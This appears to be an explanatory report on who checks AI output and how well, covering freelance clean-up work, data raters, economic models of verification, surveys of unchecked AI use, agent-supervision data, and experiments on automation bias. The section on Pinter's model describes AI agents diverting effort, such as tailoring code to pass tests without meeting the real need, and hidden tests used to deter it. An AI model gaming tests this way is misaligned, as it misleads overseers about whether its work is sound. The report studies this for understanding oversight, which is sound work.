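Clients seem to underestimate how long the work takes more than they underpay for each hour of it. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes, which would have paid well over $130 an hour, more than twice his usual rate of $65. But Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card in an AI-generated tarot deck, fixing errors such as extra fingers and two left feet. If the book's pictures had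 taken that long, Van Linda would have earned between $11 and $19 an hour.

Some freelancers can't refuse this work. Freelance Informer describes Kiesha Richardson, a writer in the US state of Georgia, who finds it demoralising but takes it because she needs the money. Half of her assignments involve rewriting AI text, and some require new research because the AI's explanations are unreliable. Competition also weakens freelancers' position. According to Search Engine Journal, the average project on Freelancer.com attracted 54 bids in 2025, up 8% on the year before.

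Freelance Informer reports that Harsh Kumar, a developer in India, is also getting more requests to repair code. His case shows that a clean-up job may need a specialist, even when the client expected AI to make one unnecessary.

### IKEA's call centres and remote assistance

Unlike many translators, IKEA's call-centre workers kept their jobs when the company introduced its chatbot in 2021, and their retraining took two years. Trattner describes them as the check on the chatbot, because they handle whatever it gets wrong or cannot judge.

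The retraining is good news for the staff, but it changes their job. Suppose 75 of every 100 customers have easy questions that take four minutes each, and 25 have hard ones that take 12. Staff who handle all of them average six minutes per customer. Once the bot takes the easy questions, the average doubles to 12 minutes, although the total time halves from 600 minutes to 300. IKEA used some of its staff's freed time to sell interior design. Another company might have cut half the jobs, or kept judging its workers by the number of calls they finish.

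Trattner doesn't report whether IKEA raised pay as the work got harder. These employees also check only the failures that reach them, so their case is weaker evidence for this view than that of post-editors, who see every sentence.

Driverless cars can also depend on people who take over when the machine needs help. AWU-CWA and TechEquity mention technicians who guide such cars from hundreds of miles away, alongside self-checkout shops that workers in India managed remotely. Remote work lets a company hire where wages are low, but the study doesn't give the car technicians' pay or home countries. Their work is therefore evidence of hidden human supervision, but not that the supervision is low-paid.

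The safety driver in the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, another of Elish's examples, had to notice the danger herself and take over in time. A remote assistant who answers a request from a stationary car has an easier task, provided that the car detects when it needs help.

### Why adoption surveys miss these workers

Adoption surveys count only people who say they use AI, so they can miss a call-centre worker who takes over conversations from a chatbot, or a translator who receives files already translated by a machine. Both may spend more of the day correcting AI output than an executive who uses a chatbot every morning.

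Surveys also miss many raters because of the kind of job they have. The *Work AI Index* covered only full-time employees, so it would have excluded the part-time employees and independent contractors who make up about 64% of respondents to the union's survey. More than half of them have at least one other job, so a survey that covers only main jobs could record a rater as a shop assistant. Raters in Kenya or the Philippines don't appear in American surveys, even if they work for American companies.

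AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the number of raters who train the main AI models at "likely tens of thousands", but they say the public data is too poor for an exact count. AI companies hire raters through chains of contractors, and many raters have signed agreements not to discuss their work. Even if 50,000 of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States were raters, a random sample of 14,000 workers would include only about four.

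### What separates well-paid from badly paid checking

The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) reports that AI companies are hiring professionals in many fields to assess the quality of their systems' work, and that these jobs vary widely in pay and required skill.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, but we can't tell whether the work pays well without knowing how many hours it takes. Someone who worked two hours for that amount would make $67 an hour, while someone who worked eight would make about $17, not much more than the raters in the union's survey.

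Rare expertise helps a checker only if the client needs it for the task. One scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer sought biology experts and then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports a similar mismatch in Europe, based on a survey of more than 5,000 people who do data work through online platforms. Many were highly educated but were migrants or had caring responsibilities that made it hard to find other jobs.

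By contrast, the article on 虎嗅网 describes the owner of a Chinese translation company who now specialises in medicine and can charge direct clients 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with the 3,500 her company charged in 2017. Her clients want someone who can protect confidential information and respond to surprises, which they don't expect AI to do. Her rates show that AI hasn't lowered the price of every language skill, but they are for live interpreting, so they don't show that correcting medical drafts pays equally well.

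A licence can also protect a checker's pay. If a hospital needs a doctor's signature on a report, it can't give the final decision to a cheaper worker, however good that worker is at spotting mistakes. But it can still hire someone cheaper to correct the draft first.

Clients may pay less for skill they can't judge. The author of a children's book can see an extra finger in an illustration and will pay someone to remove it. An American studio that can't read Czech may notice little difference between a careful subtitle and a careless one, and so may see little reason to pay $5 instead of $1.50.

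Finally, pay depends on bargaining power. In 2023, with the Alphabet Workers Union's support, people who rate Google's search results won their first raise. Their pay went from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. Their work didn't change, so its difficulty can't explain the raise.

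## The view that much AI output goes unchecked or is checked by software

People who hold this view think that much AI output reaches its users unchecked or checked only by software. They reason that AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, and that even a checker paid $15 an hour costs more than no checker. Suppose a report costs $2,000 to write and $500 to check, so checking is a fifth of the total. If AI writes the report for $5, checking becomes 99% of the total, and a manager looking for savings has almost nothing else to cut.

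### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this reasoning into an economic model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They compare two costs for each task. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

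Available knowledge includes published research and a company's private data, such as its records of unusual cases. If computing power doubles, the cost halves. The second is the cost of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = checker's wage × time until errors show ÷ checker's experience

Errors show within milliseconds when a program won't run, but it can take years to find out that an investment was bad. This delay matters even if the check itself takes ten minutes, because the checker answers for the result until the outcome is known. Experts can often foresee a problem without waiting for it, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also earn more. If doubling a checker's experience halves the wait but triples their pay, each check costs 50% more.

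A firm uses AI for a task when AI costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking fits the task's budget. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. Tasks that meet only the first fall in what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but the firm can't afford to check it.

The table shows how that zone can grow. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that errors take longer to appear in tasks that are harder to automate.

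| Case | Tasks AI does cheaply | Tasks people can afford to check | Cheap to automate, too costly to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Computing power doubles | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Checkers also lose a fifth of their experience | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Firms then double their checking budgets | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Catalini and colleagues call the second column minus the third the "measurability gap". It starts at −10 percentage points, rises to 40, and then closes at the larger budgets. They expect the gap to widen in practice because companies can keep adding computing power, while people gain experience slowly and may gain less of it once AI does the routine work.

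This conclusion depends heavily on what the model holds fixed. If software helps people spot errors sooner, or firms spend more on checking, the gap can shrink even as AI improves. The paper doesn't measure the gap in any real industry. In the model, unchecked output does damage only to the extent that the AI's aims differ from what people intended, so a large gap would do little harm if the AI were reliable enough.

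### Why competition can favour skipping the check

A firm may skip a check even when the check is worth more than it costs. Suppose a check costs $10 and prevents an average of $30 of damage. A firm that would have to pay for all the damage gains $20 by checking. If customers would bear three-quarters of it, the check saves the firm only $7.50, so the firm loses $2.50 each time. In general, a firm has a financial reason to check only if

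share of the damage it bears × damage prevented > cost of the check

In this example, the firm's share has to be above a third.

Competition adds to the pressure not to check. A rival that doesn't check can charge $10 less, and customers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work tend to choose the cheaper offer. Catalini and colleagues also point out that one firm's checking produces tools and lessons that others use without paying.

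People who hold this view expect firms to keep paying for expert checks in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failures are expensive for the firm itself. Elsewhere, they expect firms to check only a sample of the output more often, and to send out more work unchecked.

### A model in which owners may check too much

Owners also have reasons of their own to control their AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to something the owner doesn't want. A programming agent, for example, might tailor its code to pass a test without making the software do what the firm needs. The agent divides its capacity to maximise

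expected profit from useful work + *ψ* × log(1 + diverted capacity ÷ *b*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the apparent achievement, and *b*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that sets how quickly the reward from further diversion diminishes. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that the agent can't prepare for. An amount *s* of verification multiplies *ψ* by *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> and costs an amount proportional to *s*². Cutting *ψ* to a quarter of its value therefore takes twice as much verification as halving it, and costs four times as much.

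Owners pay for verification because they lose profit when AI agents divert capacity from useful work, and they may even pay for too much of it. An owner who tightens control expects more useful work at current wages. But when every firm tightens control, they all want more staff to work alongside their AI, so wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents partly return to diverting capacity. In the simplest version of the model, people would be better off if all firms cut verification slightly.

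The answer can change if diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely, such as an agent disrupting software that many companies use. An owner who controls an agent then also protects other firms, but doesn't count that benefit. Owners may therefore buy too much or too little. Pinter finds that in this case people gain if firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

The two papers differ mainly in who they assume bears the harm from bad work. In Pinter's paper, owners lose profit whenever an agent wastes capacity, so they have a reason to prevent it out of self-interest. Catalini and colleagues worry about firms that profit from their output whether or not it is right, while others bear most of the damage. A retailer that uses AI to forecast its own sales is closer to the first case, while a consulting firm that sells AI-written reports to clients who can't judge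 them is closer to the second, unless it expects to lose clients or pay refunds.

The two papers also mean different things by verification. In Pinter's model, verification deters the agent from misbehaving, so the finding that owners may overspend doesn't imply that anyone reads enough of the finished work. Neither paper estimates its model from real firms' behaviour. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, and their central answers imply that agents divert about 1% to 7% of capacity, but these are informed guesses.

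### Two-thirds of AI users have skipped a check

The most widely quoted survey result on unchecked output comes from the University of Melbourne. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Their survey covered 32,352 workers in 47 countries. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

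The 66% includes people who rarely do this. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI global report* (2025), which contains the full results, gives this breakdown:

| How often they rely on AI output without evaluating it | Share of employees who use AI |
|---|---|
| Never | 34% |
| Rarely | 24% |
| Sometimes, often or very often | 42% |

The 42% is close to the 39% in the *Work AI Index* who sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked. About half of the employees in the Melbourne survey also said they regularly engage critically with AI, for example by verifying its answers. Many people evidently check some outputs and not others, but the survey doesn't show what share they check.

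Survey answers differ between countries. In China, 78% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it (KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot*, 2025), compared with 51% in New Zealand (KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot*, 2025). Part of the difference may be that people in some countries are more willing to admit it.

High earners were the most likely to report using AI carelessly or improperly, at 70%. This measure combined several practices, including hiding AI use and breaking company rules. The figure was 65% among workers under 35 and 50% or less among older workers. High earners and young workers use AI more, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people use it.

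Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report careless or improper use (63% against 46%). This may be because they use AI for riskier tasks or recognise more of their own behaviour as careless. People who trusted AI more tended to scrutinise it less, which may explain why some confident users skip checks.

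### How people supervise AI agents

The Melbourne survey took place before AI agents were common. An agent can carry out many steps without asking the user anything, so the user has fewer chances to notice a mistake. A typical blog post written with Anthropic's chat and office products takes 13 exchanges, so the user can correct the argument after seeing the outline. Claude Code users usually give a single instruction and first see the argument in the finished post.

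Anthropic also rated how many decisions users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest came from people using Claude Code for different kinds of output. The difference remained when the company compared sessions that used the same model, so the product's design seems to affect how much people delegate.

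Delegation in Claude's chat product rose and then fell during 2025. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) tracks conversations in which a user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. These made up 27% of conversations in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly use it in an automated way. The data don't show whether anyone reads the results afterwards.

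Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, examined more directly how programmers supervise Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the program proceed automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share is above 40% after about 750 sessions, and users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

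Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more often instead. Suppose each session has ten turns, with one action to approve per turn. Over 100 sessions, new users would approve about 800 actions by hand and interrupt 50 times, while experienced users would approve fewer than 600 and interrupt 90 times. Experienced users make fewer approvals and interruptions combined, but an interruption usually means the user has noticed something or changed their mind, while an approval may be just a click.

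It is hard to tell how much of this change comes from experience, because people who dislike the tool probably give up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that some users may be adjusting the default settings to their taste as they get to know the product.

According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell from 5.4 per session in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may therefore have intervened less because there was less to correct.

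Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, citing an estimate that its Claude Opus 4.5 model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, so the model would fail half the time if a user let it work alone on such tasks. Anthropic also has a financial interest in people delegating more, because it then sells more of its product.

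Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Watching an agent's every step would therefore take half of a 40-hour week, and a user who runs several agents at once couldn't do it.

### Software that checks AI output

Firms can also have software do the checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost to verify is then the cost of a human or AI check, whichever is lower, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. They call the measurability gap's apparent closing an illusion, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

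An example shows why shared blind spots matter. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors, and a first AI reviewer catches 80% of them and misses ten. The firm then adds a second reviewer.

| Second reviewer | Detection rate on its own | Errors both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated blind spots | 80% | 2 |
| Person with unrelated blind spots | 60% | 4 |
| Another copy of the first AI, with the same blind spots | 80% | 10 |

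The person is worse than the AI on average but still adds more than a second copy of it, because the person catches six of the ten errors that the first AI reviewer missed and the copy catches none. A firm deciding whether it still needs human reviewers should count the errors that only people catch and those that only the software catches, not just compare overall detection rates.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took over some of the work. The share of changes that went through with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes grew 3.1 times, so about nine times as many changes as before had no human review. This increase doesn't show whether the automated reviewers caught more or fewer faults than people would have.

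The developers Gergely describes, who approve whatever an AI reviewer passes, add little protection against errors. In the example above, a developer like this would miss the same ten errors as the AI, but the company's records would show that two reviewers had approved the work.

Not all checking software has this weakness. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that can be much easier to check than to produce. A proof-checking program tests each step against fixed rules, so it doesn't share the AI's tendency to accept fluent arguments. The hidden tests in Pinter's model work similarly, provided the agent can't see them. But such tools check only what someone has programmed them to check. Accounting software can confirm that a column of invoices adds up without detecting that one of them is fictitious.

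### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in the US state of Utah reduces human checking in planned stages. Since October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

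The first reduction, from the 101st patient on, delays the physician's check. The physician can still discover a mistake, but the patient may already be using the wrong treatment. The second reduction, after the 500th patient, lowers the number of checks.

The table shows how quickly human involvement falls if, after the first 500 patients, the AI treats 100 a week and the physician samples ten of them. The 100 and the ten are invented numbers. The table also assumes one prescription per patient and a review of every decision up to the 500th.

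| Patients so far | Approved in advance | Reviewed afterwards | Human checks per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 450 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 850 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,350 | 0.15 |

After the 500th patient, the physician checks only one in ten new prescriptions on average. If the service grew to 1,000 patients a week and the physician still sampled ten, that would fall to one in 100. Sampling a fixed percentage of prescriptions would avoid this decline, but the physician's workload would grow with the service.

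### When checking a sample is enough

Defenders of sampling can point out that a careful person doesn't check everything. As in Lijo's model, checking isn't worth the time when the AI's errors are rare enough. And a physician who spends the day approving correct acne prescriptions has less time for patients with harder problems.

Sampling is good at detecting a system that has started to fail often, but it finds few isolated mistakes. In the Utah example, suppose the physician recognises every wrong prescription in the weekly sample of ten. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

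1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10%

The physician would take about ten weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20%, the chance of finding at least one error in the first week would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. The physician could then stop the system, but some patients would already be using the wrong treatment.

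Checking only a sample of AI outputs is easiest to defend when errors are rare, somebody will notice them, and they can be undone. A cream that irritates the skin often meets the last two conditions because the patient can see the problem and stop using it, but a severe allergic reaction does not, since it can do harm before the next weekly review.

Employers can apply the same test to office work. If AI prepares the payslips, an employee who is paid too little will probably complain, and the company can correct the amount the next month. If AI screens job applications, a candidate it wrongly rejects is unlikely to know about the mistake. An employer would never find this error by checking only the shortlist, so it would also have to check some of the rejected applications.

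## Whether the people who check catch the errors

Rereading some of the applications an AI rejected helps an employer only if the reader can recognise a wrong rejection. Nobody knows how often checkers catch errors in ordinary office work, because the errors they miss are not recorded. Researchers therefore take AI advice they already know to be right or wrong, give it to people, and record what those people do with it.

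A good checker rejects wrong AI answers much more often than right ones. The detection rate alone doesn't show this, because a person who rejects every answer catches all the errors but might as well work without AI.

### People without special training

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

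In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people could consult the chatbot, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it in 79.8% of cases.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, counting people who never opened the chatbot. That means people missed roughly three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

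The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answer after consulting it.

| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 7% |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Third, with reward and feedback | 42% | 8% |

People were good at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they received a reward and feedback. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, though this could be due to chance, and some may have run out of time.

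People who noticed an error also didn't always fix it. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, gave the correct answer instead 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. When they rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, they were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

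### When following the AI is sensible

It can be reasonable to follow an AI that is sometimes wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. People's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but they would have reached 83.3% by accepting every AI answer.

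Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a written explanation from a language model, which made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

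The written explanation helped on average because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would have stopped helping once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

An employer that looks only at average accuracy might therefore prefer the persuasive version. But that version is worse for someone whose melanoma the AI calls harmless, because a convincing explanation makes them less likely to see a doctor.

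### Doctors and medical students

The same dermatology study directly tests whether expertise protects people from an AI's errors. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, its advice had almost no effect on their accuracy.

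Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. However, if the doctors would have diagnosed only about 11.5% of those cases correctly by themselves, wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most about 11.5 percentage points, even if they followed it every time. The untrained participants started at about 70% on an easier task, so their accuracy could drop much further.

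A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task avoids part of this problem. Xu and colleagues counted the participants who were right only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of such participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors. This only modestly supports the idea that experience helps, because a student who ignores the AI and doesn't know the disease would also fall into this group.

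In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu suggests that experience might matter because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

Doctors trained to use AI can still follow its bad advice. In the 2025 trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according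 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in some cases. Their first diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The second group also received sound advice in three cases, so its averages understate the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's first diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice contained errors.

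That 62% also means doctors often reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, either because they noticed the error or because they never looked at the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. We also can't tell whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider research on doctors who use AI. It describes older experiments in which mammogram readers became much less accurate when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, and a trial in which doctors made too little use of a good AI. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Expertise can help people reject bad advice, but it can also make them too ready to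 reject good advice.

### Recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals similar to those who would oversee high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

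About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI which type they had, and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't stop the bias. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI, they favoured men. They also became more likely to reject Italians. Overall, they followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one.

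The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had picked at random. They rejected almost half of its recommendations, yet its bias still affected whom they chose. Frequent rejections are therefore weak evidence of careful supervision unless checkers reject the bad recommendations, though an employer might take them as proof.

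Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals went against the fair AI's advice partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. They would usually have earned more by following either AI every time.

The experiment tested whether people corrected unfair recommendations, not whether they spotted factual mistakes. On the researchers' data, the biased AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so a professional who wanted the best-performing applicant had a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A checker won't correct a discriminatory recommendation if they think their employer would be happy with it. Participants also asked for clearer guidance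 on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether the final decisions were right.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to screening with AI support or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer.

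To calculate these detection rates, the researchers had to find out which cancers the radiologists had missed. They followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The formula is

detection rate = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sánchez reports that for every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and 1.55 appeared later, while screening with the usual method found 5.0 and 1.76 appeared later. Screening therefore caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI (6.4 ÷ 7.95) and about 74% with the usual method.

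Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were treated.

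The AI rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study based on Norwegian screening data, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The average mammogram therefore had about 1.1 readings instead of two, so only about one in eight had a second reader.

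The second reader looked at the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In the Norwegian data, the same version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers, so it was much worse at picking out the cancers that radiologists also tend to miss.

This arrangement differs from most office checking in several ways:

- **Coverage:** A radiologist read every mammogram, however low its score.
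- **Training:** The readers were specialists who answered the same narrow question each time.
- **Evidence:** The AI pointed to a spot on an image that the radiologist could examine directly, while someone who reads an AI-written report may have to find its sources first.
- **Outcomes:** The researchers could learn which cancers everyone had missed, so they could compare the two methods fairly.

The trial compared two ways of organising screening and did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI. When the AI gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist had a chance to find it, instead of the usual two. Screening with AI could therefore do better overall even if the radiologists caught few of the AI's mistakes.

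### Why checkers miss errors

People find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this problem in Germany, where radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer. Office workers who check AI outputs could soon face a similar problem. If an AI makes an error in one output in 100 and someone checks ten outputs a day, they will be shown an error about once every two working weeks.

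Errors were much more common in the experiments than they are in real work. About half of the chatbot's answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles were wrong, half of the advice given to one group in Qazi's trial was wrong, and the dermatology AI was wrong in one case in six. Checkers might notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. But they might do better in real work because they know their own work well and have more to lose than someone solving puzzles for a researcher.

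The skin cancer experiment showed that fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation mentioned that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded expert. Readers without medical training had no easy way to tell that asymmetry alone doesn't prove a mole is melanoma.

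Colleagues who receive AI-written text can have the same problem. Rathbone, who writes for the software company Atlassian, complains about AI-written summaries of code changes that mention every file without identifying which part needs attention. Such a summary looks thorough but doesn't help the reviewer decide where to look.

Time pressure also makes people worse at catching AI errors. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle that people had to solve without AI. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles it got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. The limit seems to have made people worse at the puzzles in general, not just more trusting of the chatbot, and someone who can't solve a puzzle can't easily check the answer. Under the time limit, these users still solved 71.3% of the puzzles that the chatbot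 got right, so relying on it helped when it was accurate.

Trust can stop people from checking at all. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, 319 surveyed knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work and said they had thought critically on 59% of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that a worker reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised those odds by about 30%.

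Survey participants were also asked how AI had changed the effort of evaluating their work. They reported less effort on 55% of the occasions where the question applied, and more on 16%. Some of this reduction may be harmless, because a good draft takes less effort to evaluate than a bad one. But these are self-reports, and the researchers didn't check how many errors the participants missed.

People also evaluate AI output more thoroughly when they believe more depends on it, according to Microsoft Research. Of the 319 workers, 55 said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial, such as writing a social media post. Checking less when little is at stake is a sensible way to save time, as long as people judge the stakes correctly.

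### What helps people notice more

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a reward combined with feedback raised the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected, from 20% to 42%. Participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They also rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, so they had become better at checking and not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

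For example, the department from the first section checks 60% of its outputs and has 50 wrong ones. If its staff noticed 20% of the errors in what they check, they would catch six of the 50, and if they noticed 42%, they would catch about 13.

Employers would struggle to copy this feedback. The researchers could tell people at once whether an answer was right because they had the answers, but an employer who knew the right answer wouldn't need a checker. Employers could instead slip a few outputs with known errors into the queue and tell checkers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also make errors more common, although checkers would spend some of their time on outputs nobody needs. Since Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, we don't know whether either would have been enough alone.

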